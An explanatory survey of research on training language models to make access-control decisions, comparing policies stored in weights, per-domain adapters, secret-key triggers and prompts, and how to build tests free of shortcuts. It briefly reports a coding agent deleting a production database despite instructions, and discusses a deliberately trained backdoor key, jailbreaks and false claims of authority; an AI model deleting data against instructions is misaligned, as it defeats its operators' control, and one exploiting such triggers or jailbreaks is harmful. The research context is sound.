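# Do models fine-tuned on permission rules generalize to policies they were not trained on?

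## What it means to learn authorization

Authorization is the decision whether a user may perform a particular action on a particular piece of data. In most computer systems, an ordinary program makes that decision by checking the request against written rules. Researchers now also train large language models to make it. They fine-tune a model, continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, until it answers authorized users and refuses the rest. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that should summarize a record for a clinician but refuse the same request from an office clerk.

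A model fine-tuned on permission rules could get nearly every test request right for either of two reasons. It may have learned to apply access rules, in which case it should handle new ones. Or it may have learned only what one particular set of rules decides, in which case new rules will not change its answers.

### The parts of an access decision

In every request, a subject (a user, or a program running for that user) asks to perform an action, such as reading or deleting, on a resource, such as a file or one column of a table. The simplest way to write down a whole policy is an "access matrix", a grid with a row for each subject, a column for each resource and the allowed actions in the cells. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati point out in *Access Control* that this matrix is enormous and mostly empty in a real system. Administrators therefore group subjects and resources instead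 of filling in every cell.

Organizations usually group permissions by role. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators assign permissions to roles and roles to users. One user can hold several roles at once. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which one role inherits all the permissions of another, so administrators don't have to list the shared permissions twice. According to NIST, the US standards institute, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people used RBAC by 2010.

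If everyone in a group except one person may read a file, it is easier to permit the group and add an explicit denial for that person. *Recent Advances in Access Control*, by De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and Samarati, describes two problems that arise when policies combine permissions and denials. Some requests match no rule, and most systems deny these, a convention known as denial by default. Other requests match both a permission and a denial, and systems differ in how they resolve the conflict. In the chapter's example, Carol is both a doctor and a nurse, one rule lets medical staff read a document, and another bars nurses from it. Carol may read it if permissions take precedence, but not if denials do. Because the same rules can give opposite decisions, the convention for settling conflicts is as much a part of the policy as the rules are.

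Once the convention is fixed, a program called a policy engine can compute the answer exactly, without any judgment. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the whole procedure for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, in four lines of pseudocode. The engine receives the rules, the request and a store of facts about users and resources, such as who belongs to which team. It allows the request if the request meets the conditions of at least one "permit" rule and no "forbid" rule, and otherwise denies it. The same inputs always produce the same decision. In the paper's to-do-list application, a "permit" rule lets any user create a list, but a "forbid" rule covers interns. When an intern tries to create one, both rules apply and the engine denies the request. The team also used the proof checker Lean to prove that the design denies by default and that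 "forbid" always overrides "permit".

Training a language model for authorization is useful because people type questions, while an engine needs a formal request. Something has to work out which data an answer would draw on. A model that writes free text can also reveal restricted information without ever issuing a formal request, so Klisura and colleagues argue that permissions have to limit what the model infers and writes as well as what the database returns. However, *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes "hard" enforcement by deterministic mechanisms from "soft" enforcement by learned models, which comes with no guarantee of success. A permission-trained model is soft enforcement. Researchers still use the engine to produce the correct answers for training and scoring the model.

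### A clinic with two policies

Take a clinic whose database has one table, *patients*, with three columns: name, diagnosis and balance owed. Its staff hold one of three roles: clinician, billing clerk or intern. Policy A has four permission rules:

- Clinicians may read names and diagnoses.
- Billing clerks may read names and balances.
- Interns inherit the clinicians' permissions.
- Interns may not read diagnoses.

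Denials override permissions, and the clinic denies any request that no rule permits. Later the clinic hands its billing to an outside firm and decides that interns need to see diagnoses. Policy B therefore drops the fourth rule and narrows the second to "billing clerks may read names".

| Request | Under Policy A | Under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reads a diagnosis | Permit | Permit |
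| A billing clerk reads a balance | Permit | Deny: no rule permits it now |
| An intern reads a diagnosis | Deny: the explicit denial overrides the inherited permission | Permit: inherited from clinicians |
| A clinician reads a balance | Deny: no rule permits it | Deny: no rule permits it |

When the policy changes, two decisions flip, one from allow to deny and the other from deny to allow, even though the requests are worded identically. The correct decision for "an intern reads a diagnosis" can't be determined without the policy.

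### Two things a model could have learned

Write π for the policy, *u* for the user and *q* for the request. The correct decision is then a function of all three:

*f*(π, *u*, *q*) ∈ {permit, deny}

Klisura and colleagues define this function for models that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The policy gives each user a set of permitted tables and a set of permitted columns within each table. A query complies if it uses only permitted tables and columns. The correct decision is "permit" if some compliant query answers the question, and "deny" otherwise. Under Policy A, a clinician's permitted columns are {name, diagnosis}. A list of names with balances needs {name, balance}, and the balance column is not permitted, so the correct decision is "deny", even though a request for the names alone would be permitted.

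Now let *g* be the trained model, and let π₁, …, πₙ be the policies behind its training examples. Often *n* is 1. Two hypotheses about *g* compete:

- **General:** *g*(π, *u*, *q*) = *f*(π, *u*, *q*) for policies in general, including those outside the training collection.
- **Fixed answers:** for each training policy πᵢ the model has absorbed a table of answers *h*ᵢ(*u*, *q*) = *f*(πᵢ, *u*, *q*), and on any input it returns an entry from one of these tables, whatever the policy now in force contains.

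With real models, "equals" has to mean "nearly always equals". Security engineers know the same contrast from conventional software. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati warn that if a mechanism is tied to one policy, changing the policy means changing the whole access control system, and they recommend mechanisms that can enforce many policies.

The hypotheses agree on the training data by construction, because *h*ᵢ(*u*, *q*) is defined as *f*(πᵢ, *u*, *q*). With a single training policy, the policy never varies, so the examples don't show how the decision should depend on it. Training on more requests under Policy A would not help, and testing on new requests under Policy A would not tell the hypotheses apart. With several training policies, a model with fixed answers must also pick the right table of answers, but it can do that from anything distinctive in the input, such as the name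 of a database, without using the rules.

*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on access-control decisions generated from seven fixed rules for a class-management system. One rule, for example, is that nobody may grade homework before it has two reviews. The model reached 98.5% accuracy on requests under the same seven rules, which both hypotheses predict. This result doesn't show whether the model would decide correctly if the school raised the minimum to three reviews.

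The ambiguity can also arise within a single policy. In *Generation, Not Selection* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026), a language model proposed rules to explain a log of past access decisions, and a conventional algorithm selected among them. In one run, the method recovered eight of the nine true rules exactly, but the ninth was too broad. It covered the same 54 permitted requests as the true rule, and no denial in the log distinguished the two. On held-out data, the broader rule granted a request that the real policy denies. A wrong rule that fits the data can also be very simple. In a benchmark from *Governed Deduction* (Shu and Lin, 2026), the role name alone was enough to sort all 8,922 labelled cases.

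Real models may not fit either hypothesis cleanly. One model might apply any policy that uses the clinic's roles and columns but fail on a warehouse's policy. Another might follow simple permissions but ignore inheritance. A third might use the written policy for unfamiliar requests and its trained answers for familiar ones, so it would still refuse diagnoses to interns under Policy B. Whether a model generalizes can therefore depend on what is new about the policy.

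Learning a rule and memorizing examples can also happen in the same training run. *TRAP* (2026), a study of what language models memorize during fine-tuning, measures the two separately and uses accuracy on unseen applicants to test whether a model has learned the rule. Memorization keeps rising after validation performance peaks, and levels off after roughly ten times as many passes through the training data. So evidence that a model has memorized its examples does not show that it failed to learn the rule, and evidence that it learned the rule does not show that it avoided memorizing.

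### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on inputs paired with the exact answers wanted, adjusting the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In Klisura and colleagues' SFT data, each input contains the database layout, the question, the user's role and the permissions. About half the answers are SQL queries, and the rest are the fixed phrase "Access Denied".

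In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL suits access control well because a program can often do the scoring. *RAISE* (2026) uses symbolic evaluation, a formal check of what a policy does, to train models that write access policies. RL researchers use "policy" for the behaviour a model has learned, as Baracaldo notes, but from here on the word always means a set of access rules.

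LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which weights change in training, and it works with SFT or RL. The trainer freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small addition to it, the product *BA* of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *s*·*BA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the addition has rank 16, as in Klisura and colleagues, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. That is still more than enough to store the clinic's answers, so a small adapter is not evidence that the model learned something general.

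### Counting the errors

A model that decides requests can go wrong in two ways. A false permit grants a request that the policy denies, and data leaks. A false denial refuses a request that the policy permits, and someone cannot do their job. Suppose the clinic tries a model on 100 requests, half of which its policy denies:

| | Model denies | Model permits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy denies (50) | 40 | 10 false permits |
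| Policy permits (50) | 5 false denials | 45 |

Researchers often compress this into refusal F1, which treats "deny" as the thing to detect. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were right, 40/45 = 0.889. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, 40/50 = 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80) = 0.842

F1 does not count the 45 correct permits. A model that refused all 100 requests would be useless, yet it would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and a mediocre-looking F1 of 0.667. Klisura and colleagues found a similar result when they tested pairs of models in which one writes a query and the other checks it against the policy. With Mistral-7B in both positions, precision was 0.504, recall 0.959 and F1 0.661, about what blanket refusal would earn on an evenly split test. Because an F1 below 0.7 can mean that a model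 refuses nearly everyone, the two error counts are worth asking for as well.

### What changes after training

This matters mainly because policies change as people change jobs and data is added. When someone changes jobs under RBAC, as Ferraiolo and colleagues describe, an administrator assigns the new role and removes the old one, and the engine decides the next request accordingly. If the clinic adds a column for phone numbers, an engine that denies by default refuses access to it until someone writes a rule. A model with fixed answers has none stored for the new column, so it will produce one based on the column's resemblance to the old ones.

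Rules also change. A model that had learned Policy A would keep giving balances to billing clerks and refusing diagnoses to interns after Policy B took effect. That is one false permit and one false denial in four requests, and both errors would persist until someone retrained the model. Klisura and colleagues tested static roles and fixed database layouts, and they list changing permissions, complex inheritance and temporary delegation among the things their tests leave out.

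Putting the current rules into the model's input helps only if the model's output depends on them. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after it was clearly told to change nothing.

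## Choosing where the policy is stored

A trainer first has to decide where to store the policy. The model can learn it from training examples and hold it in its weights. The trainer can instead train a separate adapter on each body of restricted data and have an ordinary program choose which adapters to switch on. A third option is to train the model to give restricted answers only when the input contains a secret credential. Finally, the trainer can write the policy in the input and train the model to read it.

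Where the policy is stored can limit the model's accuracy in a way that more training can't fix. If the policy isn't in the input, the model computes a function *g*(*u*, *q*) of only the user and the request, which stays the same when the policy changes. Whenever two policies disagree on a request, *g* is wrong under one of them. The clinic's Policies A and B disagree on two of the four requests in the earlier table, so a model with fixed weights makes at least two errors over the eight decisions.

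### A policy in the weights

Zisad's class-management model stores one organization's rules in its weights, after training on 10,000 generated records. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) studies this design in much more detail, using two invented organizations of 20 roles each. In the Basic organization, a CEO directly supervises the other 19. In the Office organization, the CEO supervises four department managers, who each supervise three or four staff. Higher roles inherit the permissions of the roles below them. The model's input contains the user's role and the request, but no rules.

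The team built two datasets for each organization. For the synthetic one, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions and answers to suit each role, such as an IT manager's request for the latest vulnerability scan. The other reuses Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 general instructions. A clustering algorithm grouped the instructions by similarity, and the clusters determined which roles could have the answers. In one example, the CEO may learn the name of Amsterdam's largest train station, but the human resources manager may not, because the question fell into a cluster outside the manager's permissions. A model can learn roughly where the clusters lie and sort new questions into them, but there is no stated rule for it to learn.

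From each request, the team made four training instances, starting from the lowest role that may have the answer. If that role is the IT manager, the instances are:

- the IT manager asks: permit
- the manager's direct superior, the CEO, asks: permit
- someone below the manager, such as an IT support worker, asks: deny
- someone whose role does not exist in the organization asks: deny

When the lowest authorized role has no subordinates, a random role from another branch takes the third place. Each dataset has 6,000 training instances, and slightly more than half of them are permits.

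The researchers fine-tuned small BERT-type text classifiers and six larger language models. They trained the language models in two ways: as classifiers that output only True or False, and as generators that write either the answer or a refusal. The tests used 1,000 requests per dataset. Authorized roles made 500 of them, real but unauthorized roles 300, external roles 100 and malformed roles, such as "1..2" or "one.two", another 100. Half the requests were paraphrases of training requests, which the study calls "seen", and half were new, or "unseen". Qwen2.5 3B, one of the smaller language models, gave these results on the Dolly data, averaged over both organizations:

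| | Classifier | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on seen requests | 89.5% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on unseen requests | 87.5% | 72.7% |
| Mismatched roles refused | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| External roles refused | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Malformed roles refused | 44.3% | 66.8% |

The generator is less accurate than the classifier mainly because it refuses more authorized requests. It wrongly denied 23.3% of them, compared with 5.2% for the classifier. The two wrongly permitted similar shares of mismatched requests.

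The classifier dropped only two points on new requests under the organization it was trained on, with the same 20 roles, hierarchy and clusters. This shows that the model can extend a learned boundary to new text, which is useful, but both hypotheses from the previous section predict it.

A simple shortcut could also explain the near-perfect refusal of external roles. Every request in the training data appears once with an outsider's role and the label "deny", so a model can get these examples right by rejecting any role it doesn't recognize as the organization's own. If the organization later created a new role, the model would probably treat an employee in that role as an outsider and deny requests that the policy allows.

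Some serious failures don't show up in overall accuracy. The published scores match accuracy computed on only the authorized and mismatched requests, which leaves out the malformed roles, where the Qwen classifier did worst. Authorized requests make up 62.5% of the requests counted, so a model that permits everything would score 62.5%. RoBERTa Large, one of the BERT-type classifiers, nearly did this on the Dolly data for the Office organization. It granted 99.7% of mismatched requests and still scored about 64%.

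The language models also did worse on the harder organization. The six language-model classifiers wrongly permitted 4% to 19% of mismatched requests on the synthetic data for the Basic organization, and 45% to 51% for the Office organization. Almheiri and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the deeper hierarchy. That seems plausible, because a classifier can get many requests right in the Basic organization by matching the topic to the job title, but in the Office organization a department manager and the manager's staff ask about the same topics and differ only in rank.

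The team also compared ways of writing the role. A number such as "1.4" encodes a position in the hierarchy, a title such as "IT Department Manager" names the job, and a full path of titles does both. The reported average rate of false permits was 26.2% with numbers and 18.8% with titles. Most of that gap arises because the rate for numbers covers only mismatched roles, while the rate for titles also includes external roles, which models nearly always refuse. On mismatched roles alone, the rates are 26.2% with numbers and 24.6% with titles. Titles did reduce false denials, from 9.1% to 5.0%, but models refused only 27% of malformed titles, compared with 51% of malformed numbers. The published breakdown for full paths repeats several columns from the one for titles, so it can't be used to determine how paths compare.

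A trainer adds a rule to such a model by adding training examples. Almheiri and colleagues banned politics and several other topics for every role by adding refusals to the training data. A Llama 3.2 3B classifier trained on the extended data refused at least 99% of new questions about those topics. Its ordinary accuracy changed little on three of the four datasets but fell from 92% to 84% on the Basic version of Dolly. The team did not test how to change or add roles after fine-tuning, which they list as a limitation.

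### One adapter per permission domain

Another design keeps the access decision out of the learned weights. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) divides an organization's data into security domains, which are collections of records that require the same credentials, and trains a separate LoRA adapter on each domain. When a user sends a query, a conventional system authenticates the user, looks up the permitted domains and activates only the matching adapters. The paper proves that the answer then depends only on the base model and the permitted adapters, assuming that the surrounding system identifies users correctly and that nobody can tamper with the list of domains.

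Many users need several domains at once, and this is where the design gets expensive. The team tried three versions:

- **Activate** switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their outputs inside the model. It needs no extra training, but the adapters interfere with each other, and quality collapses beyond two domains.
- **Merge** combines the adapters' weights in advance for each set of domains that some user needs. It copes better with more than two domains, though quality still falls as the number grows.
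- **Union** trains a separate adapter on the pooled data of each needed combination. It works best and costs most, because *n* domains can form up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten domains allow about a thousand.

To check that the separation works, Jayaraman and colleagues define a measure called access advantage. An auditor draws questions *q* from a set of domains *S*ᵤ, asks them with those domains switched on, and asks them again with a set *S*ᵥ that shares nothing with *S*ᵤ. Write *r*(*q*, *S*) for the relevance of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, when *S* is active. With subtraction as the comparison, the system achieves an access advantage of α if

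E[*r*(*q*, *S*ᵤ) − *r*(*q*, *S*ᵥ)] ≥ α

Suppose the clinic's billing adapter correctly answers 60% of questions about balances, and its diagnosis adapter correctly answers 5% of the same questions. The advantage for that pair is 0.55.

The team measured this in two ways. The Utility Gap Index is the difference in answer quality, as in the example. The Domain Distinguishability Index measures whether an auditor can tell which domain is active using membership inference, a family of methods for guessing whether a model was trained on a given text. With Llama 3.1 8B and two active domains from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the gap in exact-match accuracy was 0.20 for Activate, 0.18 for Merge and 0.59 for Union.

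The two indices can diverge. Jayaraman and colleagues split PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, into ten artificial domains by clustering. The auditor could usually tell which adapter was active, but the utility gap was close to zero, so a user with the wrong adapter got answers about as good as those from the right one. High distinguishability therefore confirms that the switch works, but not that the restricted information is unavailable elsewhere.

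*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and similar system, chooses automatically among many adapters. A retrieval model ranks the adapters by relevance to the question, and a filter removes any that the user isn't allowed to use. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patients' payments, while the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supply costs.

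Fleshman and colleagues used text from 21 websites as stand-ins for restricted domains. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better and has a minimum of 1. When completing documents from a site, Mistral 7B had a perplexity of 1.9 with access to that site's adapter and 28.2 without it. The other three base models showed the same pattern. If a document has to be removed, only the adapter trained on it needs retraining, which they estimate can be up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on everything again.

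These systems handle a change of permissions well because an administrator can edit the policy, which sits in a lookup table outside the model. They are poorly suited to finer distinctions. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps, and *Permit* (2026) similarly notes that separate modules add overhead as roles, permission levels and domains multiply. Switching off an adapter also removes knowledge without teaching the model to refuse, so the base model will still produce some answer and may invent one.

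A newer proposal, *No More, No Less* (2026), sets a privilege level for each request instead of using separate modules. The level limits which of the model's internal computations can contribute to the answer, without changing the base weights.

### A credential that unlocks knowledge

A single model can also hold the restricted knowledge and release it only when the input contains a secret. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a key of ten random tokens, which an authorized user places in the system prompt. The method deliberately creates a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

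Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. For a request *x* about restricted knowledge and a key λ, each pair consists of a full answer and a refusal. If the key is present, the full answer is the preferred one, *y*₊, and the refusal is the rejected one, *y*₋. Without the key, the preference is reversed. The training loss in the keyed case is

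−log σ(*r*(λ, *x*, *y*₊) − *r*(λ, *x*, *y*₋))

where σ is the logistic function and *r* measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Lowering the loss widens the gap between the two answers, so the model learns to give full answers with the key and refusals without it.

On medical questions, the version based on Llama 3 8B reached an F1 of 99.83, with "answer" as the class to detect. A model that always answers would score 75. In a second experiment, which protected facts about invented authors, the F1 was 97.06. That is only slightly above the 95.24 that a model would score by answering everything, because most of the test questions concerned unprotected authors. The team also tried ten random wrong keys for each of three key lengths, and the models refused every restricted request.

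Liu and colleagues list the scheme's single fixed key and two levels of access as limitations. Users can access either all of the restricted knowledge or none of it, depending on whether they have the key. An organization can authorize another person by sharing the key, but withdrawing access from someone who knows it requires a new key and another round of training.

In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) replace the visible key with a subtle, user-dependent bias that the system adds to the wording of each query. They train the model to give sensitive information only when this signal marks the user as authorized, and report better resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions. They present the method as an extra layer of security on top of existing safeguards. Giving a known user a different signal should need no training, but reclassifying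 a kind of information from public to sensitive would need new training examples, because it changes what the model must withhold from unauthorized users.

### A policy in the prompt

The clinic could store its policy in the prompt by including its permission rules with the user's role and question. Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned models this way on database permissions. An administrator can then change the policy by editing the text, in principle without retraining the model.

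The role-aware models also receive a role in the prompt, but the permissions for that role are stored in their weights. Dolly's policy would not fit in a few lines of a prompt, because access depends on cluster boundaries that nobody wrote down. Training examples can still convey this kind of policy because, unlike a prompt, they don't require anyone to state the rules.

Written policies lengthen every input, and Klisura and colleagues found that all the systems they compared became less reliable as policies grew longer and more complex. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that access instructions in a system prompt cannot give an absolute guarantee because jailbreaks can override them. This is a strong objection to relying on the prompt as the only barrier, but it also applies to any model that holds restricted knowledge and controls its release, including one with its policy in the weights.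 When Almheiri and colleagues added false claims of authority to requests, such as a claim to be the CEO, a role-aware classifier handled only 70% of these requests correctly. Training on such attempts raised the figure to 87%.

In one experiment in *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the domains and began each query with a tag such as "use domain 1". The tags gave no meaningful access control. The utility gap was close to zero, and an auditor did little better than chance at telling domains apart. The researchers suggest that the model ignored the tags because they differed by only a token or two, and they leave other prompt structures for later work. The training, as described, also paired each question with the tag of its own domain, so the model had no examples in which the wrong tag called for a refusal. The result suggests that a model can train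 with information in its prompt without learning to use it. It doesn't show that models can't follow a written policy, because the tags contained no rules about who may read what.

### The clinic after a rule change

Suppose the clinic has built each design under Policy A and now switches to Policy B, which removes billing clerks' access to balances and gives interns access to diagnoses.

If the policy is in the weights, the clinic has to relabel the affected examples and retrain. Until it does, the old decisions stand.

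Suppose the clinic has trained separate adapters on names, diagnoses and balances. Under Policy A, clinicians use the names and diagnoses adapters, clerks use names and balances, and interns use names. Under Policy B, interns need the clinicians' combination and clerks need only names. Both combinations already exist, so even Union requires no new training, and the clinic only has to edit two entries in its table.

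The key design can't express Policy A, because clerks and clinicians need different secrets. If the clinic uses the key only for diagnoses, it can implement half of the change by giving interns the key, but it would have to control balances some other way.

When the policy is in the prompt, the clinic deletes one rule and shortens another. The model's new decisions are correct if it applies the edited text.

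Other changes have different costs. The table below adds a new role, a practice manager who may read all three columns, and a new column for phone numbers, which only clerks may read:

| Design | New practice manager | New phone-number column |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the weights | Add examples and retrain | Add examples and retrain |
| Adapters: Activate | Edit the table, but three active adapters interfere | Train one adapter, then edit the table |
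| Adapters: Merge | Merge the three existing adapters | Train one adapter, then merge it with names |
| Adapters: Union | Train an adapter on all three columns | Train an adapter on names and phone numbers |
| One key, for diagnoses | Share the key; balances need another control | Needs another control, since clinicians also hold the key |
| Policy in the prompt | Add the role and its rules | Add a rule |

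The adapter rows assume that the model itself memorizes the clinic's records. In the prompt design, a database can supply the phone numbers instead. Klisura and colleagues' models, for example, write database queries, so they don't need to remember the data.

### What success would mean in each design

A clinic that only wants to protect its data might reasonably prefer adapters, because their separation is proven and a policy change takes effect as soon as the lookup table is updated. But if interns get diagnoses on the first day of Policy B, it is because a program read the new table, not because the language model worked out that they should. A perfect access-advantage score is therefore good evidence about isolation, but no evidence about whether the model has learned authorization in general.

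A design that uses keys can show that a model reliably associates a signal with permission to answer. Liu and colleagues' tests with wrong keys show this convincingly for the range of keys they tried. But the training examples still determine which knowledge is public and which is restricted, and changing the key cannot change that.

When a policy is stored in the weights, tests on new requests measure how well the model has learned one organization's boundaries. These tests can reveal weaknesses, as the Office results do, but they can't show that the model can apply a different policy. A trainer could still test whether a model that has learned many organizations' policies learns the next one from fewer examples. If it did, that would be evidence of a reusable skill, though weaker evidence than correct decisions under a new policy with no new examples.

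The model can compute the full function *f*(π, *u*, *q*) only if the policy is in the prompt, so only this design allows the general hypothesis to be true without help from an outside program. The hypothesis can still be false in this design, because if every training prompt contains the text of Policy A, the model can learn the right answers without using that text.

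## Building a test that requires reading the policy

To find out whether a model uses the policy in its prompt, a tester has to change something that stayed the same throughout training. The right interpretation of a high score depends on what the tester changed.

### Levels of novelty

The clinic could test its model on six kinds of novelty, listed here roughly from least to most demanding:

| What is new | Clinic example | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
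|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "What is Mr Osei suffering from?" instead of "Show Mr Osei's diagnosis" | The model recognizes a familiar request in other words | Whether it uses the policy at all |
| Request | A clinician asks for names with balances, a combination missing from training | The model extends Policy A to new requests | Whether it uses the policy at all |
| Names | "Clinician" becomes "R7" in both the rules and the request | The decision doesn't depend on familiar names | Whether it can apply different permissions |
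| Assignment of permissions | Policy B replaces Policy A | The decision follows the permissions in the prompt | Whether it can apply unfamiliar types of rule |
| Type of rule | "Billing clerks may read balances only on weekdays" | The model can apply a kind of condition it never trained on | Other kinds of condition |
| Domain | A warehouse's policy on stock and suppliers | The skill isn't tied to the clinic | Domains unlike either one |

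The "seen" and "unseen" requests of Almheiri and colleagues belong to the first two rows, which a model with fixed answers can pass.

Renaming alone does not force the model to read the policy. If the training prompts always list Policy A's rules in the same order, the model could learn that the role in the first line may read the first two columns, whatever their names are. The tester should therefore also shuffle the rules and columns.

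When permissions are reassigned, the general and fixed-answer hypotheses predict different decisions only for requests whose correct answers change. The clinic has three roles and three columns, so there are nine possible requests for one role to read one column. Policies A and B disagree on two of them. A model that still gives Policy A's answers would score 7/9, or 78%, on a complete test of Policy B, but 0% on those two requests. An overall score can hide this failure, so testers should report accuracy on the changed decisions separately.

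A tester who doesn't know what a model has learned can measure its default decisions by running it with no policy in the prompt. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) does this, then tests a written policy only in its "divergence zone", the cases where the policy requires a different decision from the model's default. The study covers content moderation, so it is only indirect evidence here. It uses one policy that is more permissive than the model's defaults and another that is more restrictive. An access test also needs both, because a model that denies anything unfamiliar would do well on newly forbidden requests. The baseline is noisy because a model's outputs vary with the wording of the prompt.

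When a model has trained on many policies, its answer to a single request rarely shows whether it read the new policy, because some training policy will have permitted that request and another will have denied it. A tester can choose a new policy whose pattern of decisions across several requests matches none of the training policies, and score those decisions together.

The last two rows of the table are independent. A warehouse policy made of simple permissions is a new domain with familiar rule types, and the weekday limit is a new rule type in a familiar domain. If a test changes both at once, nobody can tell which caused a failure. New combinations of familiar rules, such as an inherited permission with an explicit denial, are a separate thing to test.

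### Where the correct answers come from

For formal policies, an authorization engine can supply the correct answers. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,594 requests from public examples for two such engines, Cedar and OpenFGA, and used the engines' decisions as labels. They put applications that shared policies together in either the development or the test data, so that near-copies of a test policy could not appear in the development data.

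Scenarios in ordinary language are harder to label. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether a company assistant picks the right action, such as answering, calling a tool, escalating or refusing, under a written policy. They first took text from real statutes and company policies and had two commercial models label the cases independently. Agreement was poor, with a κ of 0.47 in one pool and 0.40 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. On 348 cases meant to test the choice between answering and calling a tool, the labelling models chose the tool three times. Han and colleagues concluded that the text did not contain the distinction they had in mind.

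They then reversed the procedure. A program started from a set of facts, such as whether the request is prohibited and whether human approval would make it permissible. It computed the one correct action and recorded the rule that determined it. Separate language models wrote a scenario from the facts without seeing the answer. Two more models read only the finished scenario and tried to recover the facts, and the team rejected the item if either got a deciding fact wrong. Another model looked for a different reading that would change the answer. These last checks are necessary because the program can prove only what follows from the formal policy, not that the prose expresses the same policy.

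### How shortcuts get in

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of shortcut that let models answer questions about images without using the image. One is general knowledge, such as how tall refrigerators usually are. The other is accidental statistical patterns in the test. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions in one benchmark is "2".

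A model can answer some access questions correctly without reading the policy, by relying on general knowledge or on statistical accidents in the test. For example, it may deny interns access to diagnoses because hospitals often do, which happens to be right under Policy A. Or a program that generates policies may always give the first role the most access, so the model can infer the answer from the role's position. Testers can prevent the model from relying on general knowledge by choosing policies that contradict common sense. Statistical accidents are harder to avoid, because the tester may not know they are there.

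A common way to make a test require reading the policy is to pair each permitted request with a nearly identical forbidden one. Jing and colleagues wrote fifty scenarios, each of which places one operation, such as issuing a refund, in four contexts. Two contexts permit the operation and two forbid it, for instance because someone has withdrawn permission. A model that permits everything therefore gets exactly half the cases right. Qwen3Guard, a harmful-content filter that the team included for comparison, let through all 80 permitted test requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

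### The Governed Deduction experiment

Shu and Lin found in *Governed Deduction* that matching doesn't remove every shortcut. They built 4,461 matched pairs from the database permissions of Klisura and colleagues. Both members of a pair have the same query and policy but different roles, and the policy permits only one of the roles to run the query.

Shu and Lin kept all the pairs from each database in the same partition. They used 91 databases for training, 26 for choosing settings and 36 for the test, which had 1,856 cases. This split is stricter than the one in Klisura and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment. That experiment separated combinations of database and role, so a test database could have appeared in training under another role.

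They then trained three classifiers of the same type. One received the whole input. The other two were one-sided controls, models that receive only part of the input and so show whether that part gives the answer away. One control received the query and policy without the role making the attempt. The other received the attempt, including the role's name, without the query or policy. Test accuracy before and after a later repair was:

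| Input | Original names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Query and policy only | 50% | 50% |
| Role's attempt only | 100% | 50% |
| Everything | 99.19% | 50% |
| Everything, decided by a symbolic policy engine | not reported | 100% |

The 50% in the first row follows from the matching. Both members of a pair look identical without the role, so the control must give them the same answer and is right on exactly one of them. Matching therefore ensures that the answer can't be predicted from the query and policy alone, but it might still be predictable from the role alone.

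The control without the policy scored even higher than 99.19%, so the classifier's score does not show that it had learned to check roles against policies. Both scores were possible because the role's name alone was enough to determine every answer. Klisura and colleagues gave the first of each database's four roles unrestricted read access, and Shu and Lin's program always chose that role, User_1, as the permitted member of the pair. The denied member was always User_2, User_3 or User_4.

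To fix the test, Shu and Lin shuffled the four role names separately for each context and applied the same shuffle to the attempt and the policy. In the clinic, clinicians would be called "Role 3" throughout one test prompt and "Role 1" throughout another. The shuffle depended only on the context and the original name, not on the correct decision. Afterwards, every name appeared with both decisions in all three partitions.

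All three classifiers then scored exactly 50%, because each answered "permit" for all 1,856 cases. The symbolic policy engine still got every case right, so the shuffle had not made the questions unanswerable.

The classifiers only counted words and two-word phrases, multiplied each count by a learned weight and added up the results. The two members of a pair differ only in the role name, so such a classifier can prefer one only by giving its name a higher weight, and that weight is the same in every context. Once the names are shuffled, no set of weights helps. A language model can compare the name in the request with the same name in the policy, but Shu and Lin didn't test one. Their experiment is strong evidence about how to construct a test, but it doesn't show whether language models can learn authorization. They point out that they have now studied this test set, so anyone who builds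 a better learner needs new data to confirm it.

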